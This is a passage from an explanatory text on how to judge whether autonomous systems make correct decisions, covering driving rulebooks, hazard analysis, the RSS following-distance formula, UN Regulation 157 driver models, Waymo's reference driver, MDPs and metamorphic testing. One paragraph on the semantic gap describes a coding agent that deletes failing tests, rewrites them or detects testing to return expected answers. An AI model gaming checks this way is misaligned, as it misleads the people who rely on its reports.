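Suppose also that the car can carry on, merge left or stop, and that three things can vary: whether the right-hand lane is closed, whether the left-hand lane is occupied, and whether the line between them is solid. That makes eight situations. In the four where the right-hand lane is open, the car may carry on. If it is closed, the car may merge if the left-hand lane is free and the line is broken. In the other three, every action breaks a rule.

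With real speeds and distances, there are too many situations to list, but a program called a solver can search for one in which the rules permit no action. The testers should also look for situations in which the rules permit too much. For example, all four rules allow the car to pass within a hand's breadth of a road worker at full speed.

Some contradictions come from careless drafting, and rewording removes them. Others are real conflicts between things people want, and these need a ranking. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed a format for this called a rulebook. Each rule scores a drive by how badly the drive violates it, and some rules rank above others. Drive A is at least as good as drive B if, for every rule that A violates more than B, there is a higher-ranked rule that B violates more than A.

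Suppose the left-hand lane is free but the line is solid. In drive A, the car stops at the cones for 40 seconds until a road worker waves it across. In drive B, it crosses the line immediately. If the rule about solid lines ranks above the rule about stopping, A is better. A would still be better if the road worker took an hour, because no amount of violating a lower-ranked rule outweighs violating a higher-ranked one. Testers who think an hour is too long can add a rule against blocking a lane for more than a minute and rank it above the solid-line rule. The car should then still wait 40 seconds, but cross the line rather than wait an hour.

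A rulebook may also leave two rules unranked. If it doesn't rank the rule against crossing a solid line relative to the rule against stopping, neither drive ranks above the other, and both belong in the set of acceptable actions. Leaving rules unranked is a convenient way to record that the people who wrote the standard did not settle a question or did not think it mattered.

Logic can apply a ranking of priorities, but the ranking has to come from elsewhere. Shinde and colleagues hold that safety, compliance, comfort and efficiency all bear on every competency at once. They decline to rank the four, and they list how to weight them in different conditions as an open problem. They also report that catalogues of ranked rules have substantially reduced violations in simulated driving. Because those are violations of the catalogue's own rules, the reduction is good evidence that software can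 follow a ranking but no evidence that the ranking is right.

### Working backwards from harm

Traffic rules cover only situations that legislators considered. Hazard analysis starts instead from the harm people want to prevent. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Analysts name the losses they want to avoid, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and then ask how each control action could lead to a hazard. The table applies the four standard ways this can happen to the action "merge left".

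| How the action becomes unsafe | At the closed lane | Expected decision that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not do it | The car stays in its lane and reaches the cones | Merge, or stop before the first cone |
| The car does it in the wrong circumstances | The car moves left into the van | Start only when the gap is large enough |
| The car does it too early, too late or out of order | The car swerves at the last moment, with no room to brake if the van speeds up | Start while there is still room to stop |
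| The car stops too soon or continues too long | The car halts halfway, blocking both lanes | Complete the merge or return fully to the old lane |

The last row is useful because none of the four rules above covers it adequately. A car that stops straddling a broken line violates only the rule against stopping, just as it would if it stopped within its own lane.

The Department of Defense recommends the method for finding gaps and ambiguities in requirements, but warns that the results are qualitative and that their quality can vary widely with the skill of the analysts and the participation of people who know the field. The method also does not directly produce probabilities or severities, so the table cannot be used to judge whether a late merge is worse than a long stop, as a ranking requires. Because the analysis starts from harm, a car that never leaves the depot satisfies everything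 in the right-hand column, and the analysts need another source for the requirement that the car reach a destination.

### The careful and competent driver

Many people would judge the car at the cones by asking what a good driver would do. British law already judges human drivers this way. A person commits careless driving if their driving falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous driving if it falls far below and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends this idea to machines by requiring the government to frame its safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

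The careful-driver standard works well in cases that the rules don't cover. For example, a careful driver would slow down for a mattress on the road even if no rule required it. The standard is also demanding, because drunk and tired drivers lower the average, so a system could be safer than the average driver and still fall short.

But the phrase serves different purposes in the two laws. A court judges one person's driving on one occasion, while the Act refers to a level of safety, which one would naturally measure over many journeys. A fleet could have very few crashes and still occasionally stop abruptly for a shadow, which no careful person would do. An evaluator who wants to judge single decisions therefore cannot simply adopt the Act's wording and has to decide how far a good overall record excuses a bad decision.

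The comparison also depends on what the imagined driver can see. The car may have sensors on its roof and a radar that works through fog. If it hits a cyclist whom its lidar detected but no person could have seen from the driver's seat, it would pass the comparison with a person, though most people would probably still blame it. A person can also read a road worker's gesture at a glance, while the car may need help. Regulators have turned the careful driver into numerical models with fixed reaction times and braking rates, which makes the standard less vague but adds new assumptions.

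Military testers have a more concrete standard to use, since armed forces already test their personnel. The Department of Defense recommends using existing proficiency standards as baselines for machines that take over the same tasks. If a crew must find a certain share of practice mines in a set time to qualify, testers can give the same test to the vehicle that replaces it. This is consistent with the department's advice not to assume that a machine should work as people do, as long as the baseline concerns the result and not the method.

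The department lists several limits. A standard for human operators may not exist, or may be irrelevant to the machine. Some standards are subjective and depend on an expert's interpretation, and any standard can be hard to adapt to new capabilities. Examinations for people also omit abilities that examiners can take for granted, so no crew has to show that it can tell a mine from a picture of one. In 2025, the department said the tools for such standards were still in development.

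### When qualified people disagree

The comparison with a careful driver assumes that careful drivers would mostly agree, but in some fields qualified people don't. In triage, for example, a medic with too little time and equipment decides whom to treat first. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the disagreement to the different importance that health professionals give to urgency, overall benefit (which may favour younger patients) and cost to society. If six of ten experts choose one patient and four choose the other, using the majority's choice as the expected decision marks four experts as incompetent.

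The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, set up a programme called In the Moment to study such decisions. DARPA (2022) argued in its announcement that conventional evaluation needs people to agree on the right outcome, because their agreement creates the ground-truth data. Researchers in the programme instead ask whether the machine decides as a particular trusted person would. They hope people will then be willing to hand decisions over to it, which is what Turek (2024), the programme's manager, means by trust.

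In the triage scenarios of *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), the test oracle depends on how the system is meant to decide. Each possible answer carries a label, such as high or low risk aversion. A machine set to decide like a risk-averse person passes if it picks the answer labeled high risk aversion.

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers measure stable attributes of a person's decision-making, such as how strongly a medic puts saving the most lives ahead of treating the worst injured. Participants work through short cases that force a choice. In one, they see two casualties and pick one of five courses of action. The researchers turn each person's answers into a probability distribution, which preserves how much their choices vary from case to case. They do the same for the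 machine, and the similarity between the two distributions is the alignment score. Participants then see the choices of several anonymous decision-makers, without knowing which are machines, rate how much they trust each one, and say whether they would delegate to it.

*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the software contractors, describes one way to build such a machine. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a simple calculation picks the option closest to the target person's values. DARPA (2023) gave the evaluation to a different company, CACI, so the builders did not evaluate their own work.

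In an early trial with 32 medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust. They suspected that the scenarios were unclear and that about 12 cases per attribute were too few, since they had earlier estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50. For the next study they trimmed the scenarios, displayed injury severity scores, and showed the options that each decision-maker had rejected. Alignment then predicted trust and delegation for the attribute about saving the most lives, but not for the one about favouring patients likely to recover a good quality of life. When they rescored the same answers against those of a larger reference group, they found the link for both attributes. They devised the new scoring after the old one had shown the link for only one, so the result does not deserve much weight until someone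 repeats it with new participants.

A later study, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, tested different attributes with 64 military medical staff. It found a significant correlation between alignment and trust, 0.22 when attributes were tested singly and 0.23 when they were combined. If these are ordinary correlations, alignment accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. Yet when participants had to choose between an aligned machine and an unadjusted one, they chose the aligned machine 85 per cent of the time, which is the figure Kitware gives as the goal for the programme's second phase. The two findings are compatible, because somebody who trusts one machine only slightly more than another will still pick it whenever they have to choose.

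For an evaluator, the studies' main limitation is that they measure whether people would delegate to the machine, not whether its choices are good. McVay and colleagues, for example, test "affiliation focus", the tendency to put patients from one's own unit first. A medic with this tendency may well trust a machine that shares it, but under the First Geneva Convention only urgent medical reasons may determine the order in which the wounded receive treatment. A sensible standard would be a rulebook that first uses rules of this kind to exclude options nobody may choose, and then, in some of its lower ranks, uses the preferences of the person in charge to choose among the rest.

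How well the method will work in other fields is not yet known. DARPA's *In the Moment* page still lists a theory that predicts delegation across domains among the programme's goals.

### What people meant and what they wrote

Each of these sources leaves a difference between what people intend and what they specify, which safety engineers sometimes call the semantic gap. For example, if a programmer asks a language-model agent to make all of a program's tests pass, the agent can satisfy the request by deleting the tests that fail. If the programmer adds "without deleting tests", the agent can edit the failing tests to expect the program's wrong output. If the programmer forbids that too, the agent can make the program detect when it is being tested and return the expected answers.

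Making the specification longer would not close the gap. Each addition blocks a route that somebody has thought of, and the machine may find others. Additions introduce new words that need interpreting, such as "contact" for the robot arm or "recent" for the car that drops back behind a van. They can also conflict with existing requirements. Even the short list of 21 competencies contains 210 pairs, and some conflicts appear only when three or more requirements apply together.

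More fundamentally, the people who commissioned the car may not have a complete intention for a specification to record. They have probably never considered, for example, whether it should cross a solid line to avoid blocking an ambulance. They will form a view when they see the case, and the triage studies suggest that different people will form different views.

Too much detail can also defeat the purpose of an autonomous system, which is to choose actions in circumstances its designers did not work out beforehand. If engineers could list every circumstance and the right response to each, they could store the list and look up the answer. The robot-arm team that specified everything had, in effect, tried to write such a list.

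Evaluators can still make the gap easier to notice by writing the purpose next to each requirement, as in "do not touch anything except the tool, so that nothing breaks and nobody gets hurt". A tester can then record one verdict on the wording and another on the purpose. When an arm knocks over the unlisted mug, it passes on the wording but fails on the purpose, and the team knows which requirement to rewrite. When a car crosses a solid line to let an ambulance through, the verdicts are reversed, and somebody with the authority has to decide whether the rule needs an exception.

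## Computing the correct decision from a model

Once testers have settled what to assume about other road users, they can sometimes use a reference model to calculate the expected decision instead of debating it. A reference model is a set of formulas or a program that takes a situation and returns a verdict, such as "this gap is too short" or "a careful driver would have avoided this crash". Two testers who enter the same inputs into the same model will always get the same verdict, but it may be wrong because it depends on assumptions that somebody chose.

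### A formula for the following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a reference model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three researchers work at Mobileye, which develops driving systems, and they wanted an alternative to proving a car safe by driving it many miles. They estimated that it would take about 30 billion miles to show that a car kills a thousand times less often than human drivers, and that engineers would have to repeat those miles after every change to the planning software.

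RSS starts from the duty of care in law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A car with vehicles on every side can't stop one of them from swerving into it, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't try to guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. They try to guarantee that it will never cause one. They turn five common-sense rules into mathematics, including "do not cut in recklessly" and "right of way is given, not taken". The rule against hitting someone from behind produces a minimum following distance:

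d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ α_max ρ² + (v_r + α_max ρ)² / (2β_min) − v_f² / (2β_max)}

- d_min is the smallest safe gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the car ahead.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the car ahead.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- α_max is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- β_min is the weakest braking the rear car will apply afterwards.
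- β_max is the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from the car ahead.

IEEE 2846 requires testers to limit these quantities. The formula describes a bad case in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating, and the rear car then brakes only weakly. The calculation has the same parts as the earlier one for the car behind the van, except that the rear car may speed up before it brakes.

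The table shows the formula calculated with example values. Both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the response time is 1 second. The rear car may accelerate at 3.5 m/s² during that second, and it then brakes at 4 m/s² or more.

| | Car ahead brakes at up to 6 m/s² | Car ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before braking: 20 × 1 + ½ × 3.5 × 1² | 21.75 m | 21.75 m |
| Rear car's braking distance: 23.5² / (2 × 4) | 69.0 m | 69.0 m |
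| Braking distance of the car ahead: 20² / (2β_max) | 33.3 m | 25.0 m |
| Minimum gap | about 57.5 m | about 65.8 m |

A car that keeps a 60-metre gap is therefore driving correctly under the first assumption and too close under the second.

The verdict also determines what the car must do next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous if the gap is below the minimum, and they define a "proper response" to it. The car may do anything during the response time except accelerate by more than α_max. It must then brake by at least β_min until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. At 60 metres, a tester will expect the car to start braking within a second if they assume 8 m/s², but not if they assume 6 m/s².

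They prove that a car which always responds this way never hits the car ahead, provided that the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than β_max. If the gap is safe, no collision can happen before it becomes unsafe. At that moment the car still has enough room to complete the proper response, which lasts until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not move off until the gap is safe, so in both cases the argument repeats from a safe gap. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this part of RSS, including the claim that the distance is optimal, in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

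This proof is possible because the chosen rules let the car work out its response to each nearby vehicle separately and then obey the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this approach would fail if the rules also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind. A car with one vehicle braking ahead and another closing in behind would then have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

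### Objections to the formula

The proof fails if the car ahead brakes harder than β_max, and the rear car cannot determine how good the other car's brakes are. A very large β_max is impractical. If it is infinite, the last term disappears and the car must treat every moving vehicle as if it stood still, which requires a gap of about 91 metres in the example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that traffic could not flow normally under such a rule. They want regulators to set the values, which would then define what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others.

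*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes this choice as fundamentally social, because RSS separates acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving, and societies differ in what they accept. Testers can't settle it by collecting more measurements of braking performance.

A tester can calculate how much the decision depends on the assumed braking of the car ahead. In the example, 60 metres is enough as long as that car cannot brake harder than about 6.5 m/s². This limit is more useful than a "pass" or "fail" because anyone who knows the traffic on that road can judge whether 6.5 is plausible. The other inputs matter at least as much. With the car ahead braking at 6 m/s², the minimum gap drops from 57.5 metres to under 37 if the rear car holds its speed during the response time instead of accelerating. It drops to about 36 metres if the rear car still accelerates but responds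 in half a second. A manufacturer can therefore reduce the required gap more by proving that its car responds quickly than by showing that other cars brake less hard.

The formula also takes the speeds and the gap as inputs, so the result depends on whether a tester uses the true values or those in the car's world model. Suppose β_max is 8 m/s² and the car's radar reports a gap of 67 metres when it is really 60. The car's decision not to brake is then correct according to its world model but wrong according to the true values, so engineers should look for the fault in perception.

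### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

RSS gives a minimum gap, but it doesn't settle what to expect of an automated car when another driver suddenly takes that gap away. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) addresses this for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a central barrier and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the UN treaty register lists 57 parties to it. It forbids the system to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To decide what is preventable, an annex simulates a "competent and careful" human driver in three situations: a vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. If the simulated driver crashes, the situation counts as unpreventable.

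Such sorting protects a car from being rejected for failing a test that no car with its brakes could have passed. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call this error a false rejection and find that most methods for generating critical situations ignore it. They also warn of the reverse error, false acceptance. For example, if a car reaches a green light at a speed and distance that let it drive through without changing anything, a careful system and a reckless one will both pass the test.

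The annex offers two driver models as guidance, and both can only brake. In model 1, vehicles normally wander up to 0.375 metres from the centre of their lane. When a vehicle in the next lane goes beyond that, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025, *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*).

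In model 2, the driver predicts where both vehicles are going. The driver compares the time the other vehicle needs to reach the car's path with the time the car needs to get completely past that vehicle. If the paths conflict, two scores between 0 and 1 determine the braking. The proactive score rises when the gap is too short for the car to stop comfortably if the other vehicle brakes hard. The critical score rises when the car is about to run into the other vehicle even if that vehicle keeps its speed. When only the proactive score is above zero, the driver brakes at up to 4 m/s², which the annex treats as comfortable. The critical score can raise this to 6 m/s². The driver's reaction time is 0.75 seconds.

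### One cut-in, sorted

In a hypothetical cut-in, the car is travelling at 20 m/s and a van in the next lane at 10 m/s, so the car gains 10 metres on the van every second. When the van is 24 metres ahead, it starts drifting towards the car's lane at a steady 1 m/s. Both vehicles are 2 metres wide, and each lane is 3.5 metres wide.

The driver in model 1 does nothing until the van has drifted 0.375 metres, which takes 0.375 seconds. Perception and reaction take another 1.15 seconds, so braking starts at about 1.5 seconds. By then the gap is 8.75 metres. Losing 10 m/s of speed while the brakes build up takes about 9.5 metres, so the car hits the van at a relative speed of about 12 km/h. Model 1 therefore classifies the cut-in as unpreventable. If the van had started one metre further ahead, the driver would have narrowly avoided the collision.

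For the driver in model 2, the paths conflict as soon as the van starts to drift, because the van will reach the car's path in 1.5 seconds and the car needs more than 3 to get past. The proactive score is already 1, since any gap below about 43 metres is unsafe at these speeds under the annex. The driver starts comfortable braking after 0.75 seconds, with 16.5 metres left. Even without harder braking, the car matches the van's speed with about 2 metres to spare, so the same cut-in is preventable under model 2.

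The main text of the regulation contains a third test. The system must avoid a vehicle that cuts in at a steady, lower speed if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and if

time to collision > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. The time to collision counts from the moment the van's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The right-hand side comes to 1.18 seconds. If the tyre starts 0.75 metres from the far edge of the marking, it reaches the reference point after 1.05 seconds, with a gap of 13.5 metres and a time to collision of 1.35 seconds. So the car has to avoid the van.

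| Part of the regulation | Finding for this cut-in |
|---|---|
| Driver model 1 | Unpreventable: braking starts after about 1.5 seconds, too late |
| Driver model 2 | Preventable: braking starts after 0.75 seconds |
| Cut-in requirement in the main text | The system must avoid the collision |

A manufacturer could not use model 1 to excuse this crash, because the requirement is binding and the annex is only guidance. But where the main text gives no formula, the tester's choice of model may determine the verdict.

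### How competent and careful are the models?

Olleja and colleagues compared the two models with human drivers. They took 38 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each case, another vehicle cut in and an attentive driver avoided a crash by braking. They reconstructed each case in a simulator, removed the driver's reaction so that the car continued at constant speed, and let each model take over. If nobody had reacted, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash.

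Model 1 reacted in 34 of the cases and braked later than the person in 27 of them. Its median delay relative to the person was half a second over all 34. It crashed in three cases, all with the other vehicle moving sideways quickly. Olleja and colleagues blame the fixed thresholds and reaction times, which are the same for a gentle drift and a violent swerve. They also note that the regulation gives no source for these values. Model 2 never crashed, but it braked earlier than the person in 28 of the 38 cases, and its median over all 38 was 0.7 seconds earlier. It once braked for a vehicle that was still two lanes away.

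If the benchmark driver reacts too slowly, a car can pass the evaluation even though it hits vehicles that an attentive person would have avoided. If the benchmark driver brakes at the first hint of a drift, the evaluation will count some crashes as preventable that no person would have prevented, which makes the standard stricter than its name suggests.

Olleja and colleagues chose only cases in which the human had avoided the crash, which can't explain much of the difference because only 3 of the 685 cut-ins they started from were crashes. However, they also left out drivers who steered instead of braking, and three crashes are too few to estimate how often model 1 falls short.

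A defender of the regulation can also reply that the models never control a car. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, presents them as a way to separate preventable from unpreventable situations, and the annex states that automated systems are expected to prevent some of the crashes it classes as unpreventable. The reply is a fair defense of model 2, because braking gently and early in a simulator inconveniences nobody. It doesn't defend model 1, whose only purpose is to identify the crashes that a careful driver could prevent.

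### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a reference driver that avoids the fixed reaction time. Its name is NIEON, for a non-impaired road user with their eyes on the conflict. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the response time comes from a straight line fitted to the behaviour of human drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict arose:

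T = a + bR

T is the response time, and R is the ramp-up time, roughly how long the evidence of a conflict takes to build up. R is short when a van swerves across suddenly, so the simulated driver responds quickly. Like a person, the driver takes longer when the van drifts over gradually.

The tests put Waymo's software and the NIEON driver into the same scenarios, always as the responder, the road user who has to deal with a conflict that someone else started. Waymo compares the two on collisions and on collisions that cause injury. It can make the benchmark stricter by lowering the intercept a, which has much the same effect as picking a driver from a faster percentile of the population. If a falls by 0.3 seconds, a simulated driver travelling at 20 m/s starts braking 6 metres earlier.

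Waymo's acceptance criterion compares its software with NIEON, a more demanding benchmark than the average driver because NIEON is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. However, Waymo built both the software and the benchmark, and it sets the benchmark's intercept. Waymo says the intercept follows from the minimum level of acceptable risk it has established for each group of scenarios. This gives a reason for the number, but the number still depends on Waymo's judgement of acceptable risk. An outside evaluator could test how much this matters by finding the intercept at which the software and the benchmark do equally well, then checking how many human drivers respond as fast as the benchmark does at that intercept.

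The tests cover only how the car responds to conflicts, so they can't show whether it starts them. RSS partly addresses this, since its rules apply to the car that cuts in as well as the car behind.

### Tasks with several steps

Following-distance and cut-in situations last only seconds. In other tasks, the value of an action becomes clear only several decisions later, so a tester who judges each action by its immediate result will misjudge some of them.

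Engineers often describe such tasks as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each possible next state, and a goal or a scheme of rewards. "Markov" means the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Anything in the past that still matters, such as how much battery the system has used, must therefore be part of the state.

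Suppose an undersea survey vehicle has finished its work outside a harbour, and its crew wants it back. It can take a narrow channel, which brings it home with probability 0.8. Otherwise the current sweeps it into a side basin. Or it can take a longer route, which succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise the battery runs out and the vehicle is lost. From the basin, it can try the channel once more, which succeeds with probability 0.4, or surface and call for a boat, which succeeds with probability 0.7. If the option it chooses there fails, the vehicle is lost.

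Two quantities rank the actions. V(s) is the best achievable probability of reaching the goal from state s. Q(s, a) is the probability of reaching it if the system takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′)

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum covers every possible next state. The calculation runs backwards from the goal. In the basin, calling for a boat is the better action, so V there is 0.7. Outside the harbour, the channel scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94, and the long way round scores 0.9. The channel is therefore the correct decision, although a tester who looked only at the next step would mark it as a mistake.

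Real tasks have loops and many more states. A planner can handle these by guessing every V, then repeatedly recalculating them all from the equations until they settle. The testing tool AIProbe evaluates an agent by comparing it with a planner. Model checkers, which earlier sections mentioned for proving things about an agent's beliefs, can also calculate these probabilities. A probabilistic model checker takes the MDP and a question in formal logic, such as "what is the highest possible probability of eventually reaching the goal?", and returns V for every state and Q for every action. It can also calculate the lowest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state, which matters when the action most likely to reach the goal is also the most dangerous.

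Small changes to the model can reverse the ranking. If the current sweeps the vehicle into the basin 40 per cent of the time instead of 20, the channel scores 0.88 and the long way round becomes the correct choice. The two routes score the same when the probability is one third, so a tester who can't measure the current precisely may still be able to show that the probability is above or below that value.

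The ranking also assumes that the system will choose well later. Suppose the vehicle's software always retries the channel from the basin and never calls for a boat. If that vehicle takes the channel, it gets home with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88, so it would do better to go the long way round. A tester can allow for this by fixing the vehicle's known behaviour in the model, which leaves no choices to optimise, and recalculating. The result is the best decision for a system with this fault, rather than the ideal decision given by the first calculation.

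### Using a model checker to grade language models

*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses these exact rankings as a test oracle. Engineers often train a neural network to act in an MDP and then ask a language model to explain why the network chose a particular action, but the explanation may sound right and be false. Gross and Spieker therefore test whether language models can correctly identify the facts that any such explanation would depend on, such as which action is best in a given state, which of two states is safer, and whether a state is a dead end from which the goal cannot be reached.

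They built seven small environments, including a slippery grid with holes, the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, a job-scheduling task and a dam with random inflow. They used the model checker Storm to calculate the true answers, then asked three open-weight language models up to ten kinds of question. For each kind, they selected up to 20 cases, preferring those likely to be hard, for instance because two states were almost equally good.

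The best model, Qwen3.5, scored 0.85 on average, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70, and the small Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43. Random answers scored 0.51. The small model fell below chance only on the hard cases, and roughly matched random answers on randomly chosen cases. Scores varied widely between tasks. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river crossing, a famous puzzle that was probably in its training data, but 0.59 on job scheduling. Across all models, the hardest kinds of question were spotting dead ends in a set of states and naming the worst action, which are the facts a person would most want before letting a machine continue.

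Gross and Spieker write that a probability counts as correct only if it equals the model checker's result. But random answers to that question scored between 0.45 and 0.75, which would be practically impossible if only exact matches counted, so the scoring presumably gave partial credit. A score of 0.70 therefore probably does not mean that 70% of the answers were correct.

Gross and Spieker argue that the results indicate how far to trust the same language models where there is no formal model to check them against. They concede that the findings may not carry over to larger tasks or other language models, and that rewording a prompt can change the scores. Failure on a four-by-four grid is a good reason to distrust a language model elsewhere, but success is weaker evidence that its explanations are reliable, because a language model can identify the best action and still misstate why the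 network chose it.

The size of the model limits this method. Each added detail multiplies the number of states, and someone has to measure or guess the probabilities for every state. Engineers can often shrink the problem by modelling only the part of the task where the decision is in doubt, as in the harbour example, where two locations were enough. To do this, they have to know which details they can safely leave out. They probably know this for a delivery robot that waits for a lift, but for a car on a busy street they would need probabilities for what every pedestrian and driver will do next, including how each will react to the car.

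## Judging a decision when no right answer can be computed

For many decisions, such as those of a car on a busy street, testers have no model that can calculate the right answer. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) attributes the difficulty of assessing the output of a car's planning software to the lack of an oracle for the "correct" trajectory. Testers then have to rely on partial oracles. They can check whether two decisions are consistent, whether a drive broke a rule that should always hold, whether several systems agree, and whether people who watch a recording approve of the driving. All of these methods miss some errors, and most also reject some good decisions.

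### Changing the situation in a known direction

In metamorphic testing, a tester runs the system in one situation, changes the situation in a way that should have a predictable effect on the decision, and runs the system again. The predicted relationship between the two decisions is called a metamorphic relation.

Suppose the car has stopped at the cones and is waiting to merge. Vehicles pass in the left-hand lane at 50 km/h, and the gaps between them grow from 2 seconds to 8 in half-second steps. The testers record the first gap that the car accepts. Then they wet the road and repeat the run with the same traffic. Braking takes longer on a wet road, so the car should not accept a shorter gap than before:

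g_wet ≥ g_dry

If the car takes a 5-second gap on the dry road and a 4-second gap on the wet one, at least one decision is wrong, even though the testers never settled how long a gap should be. But if it pulls out into a 2-second gap both times, it passes the test despite driving recklessly, because the test only requires the wet-road gap to be no shorter than the dry-road gap. The testers also need a tolerance. If the accepted gap varies by half a second between identical dry runs, a half-second difference between dry and wet runs isn't evidence of a wrong decision.

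A relation can also miss a fault because the change never touches the faulty part. Yu, Mang and colleagues (2023), in *Retromorphic Testing*, give an example from ordinary software, the Fourier transform, which converts N measurements x₀, x₁, … into N frequency components:

X_k = Σ x_n exp(−2πi kn/N)

A programmer types 1 instead of 2 in the exponent. The testers check that adding a constant to the first measurement x₀ adds the same constant to every output. This relation is mathematically correct, but the faulty program also satisfies it, because n is 0 for the first measurement and the exponential is then 1 whatever number the programmer typed. Similarly, testers can't use the wet-road relation to discover that the car overlooks motorcycles if only vans drive past.

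Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, tried the method on simulated drones. In the drones' software, each obstacle within a set distance acts like a repelling force that grows as the drone gets closer. The drones flew at 1 m/s between points 100 metres apart. Adigun and colleagues wrote four relations and describe two of them:

- One drone flies from A to B past obstacles and then back. It should make at least one avoidance manoeuvre in each direction.
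- Two drones fly there and back on separate paths without obstacles. Neither should make any avoidance manoeuvres, and each should cover about the same distance in about the same time both ways.

The relation for two drones failed only once, when a drone was slow to register that it had arrived and the times differed by about 7 seconds. Adigun and colleagues attributed this to overload and raised the tolerance from 3 seconds to 10. The relation then always held, but it could no longer detect a 7-second delay.

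The relation for one drone held even when the drone flew badly. In one run, it took 252 seconds and 190 metres to reach B, then 76 seconds and 127 metres to return. It typically made about 12 avoidance manoeuvres in one direction and 6 in the other, because it kept backing away from an obstacle until it was out of range, then approaching it again. Adigun and colleagues had planned to require equal numbers in both directions, but dropped this because a drone may correctly take a different path each way. Twice, the drone touched a fire truck because its lidar scans only one horizontal plane. A relation that counts manoeuvres can't detect such contact.

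Adigun and colleagues conclude that metamorphic testing has great potential for autonomous systems. However, most of the faults they describe seem to have shown up in the flight logs rather than as violated relations. The study is therefore stronger evidence that testers learn about a system by comparing pairs of runs than that a program can judge the runs for them.

### Rules that should hold in every run

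A property monitor is a program that reads the record of a run and checks whether certain statements are true of it. Evans, Soffa and Elbaum (2020), in *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles*, studied the oracles that were openly available for driving software and identified four kinds of property:

- Safety: something bad never happens. For example, the car never exceeds the speed limit.
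- Liveness: something good happens, such as the car getting within 12 metres of its destination.
- Timeliness: something is bad only if it lasts too long, such as driving on a lane marking for more than three seconds.
- Temporal order: events happen in a certain sequence, such as at least two seconds of braking before a collision.

Take the safety property that the car must never enter an occupied crossing:

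□ (occupied(*c*) → ¬enter(*c*))

The monitor doesn't need an expected decision, because the car may stop, slow down or turn off before the crossing. It needs ground truth about who is on the crossing, because a monitor that reads the car's world model will miss every pedestrian the car missed. A car that waits forever at an empty crossing also satisfies the property, so testers need to combine the property with a liveness property, which requires the car to move on eventually.

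Monitors are good at finding faults. *DriveFuzz* describes a tool that varies simulated driving scenarios and checks them against traffic rules. The tool found 30 new bugs in two driving systems and three more in the simulator. But counting violations is a poor way to measure the number of faults. *SafePlanner* (2026) reports 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests of the planning software in Baidu's Apollo system, and traces them to 15 categories of cause. A system with 400 violations from one fault may be much easier to repair than a system with 20 violations from ten faults.

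A monitor also detects only violations of the properties someone specified. Many simulated driving tests check only whether the car stays in its lane. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) shows a simulated car that drives through a red light and still passes such a test because it stayed in its lane.

Monitors also reject some good driving. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined a widely used score that combines rules about collisions, lane keeping, progress and comfort. They collected recordings of human drivers that scored badly and asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. Of the 33,577 two-second clips the annotators judged, only 15.3 per cent counted as failures. One driver with a low score, for example, had crossed into the opposite lane to get around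 a construction zone.

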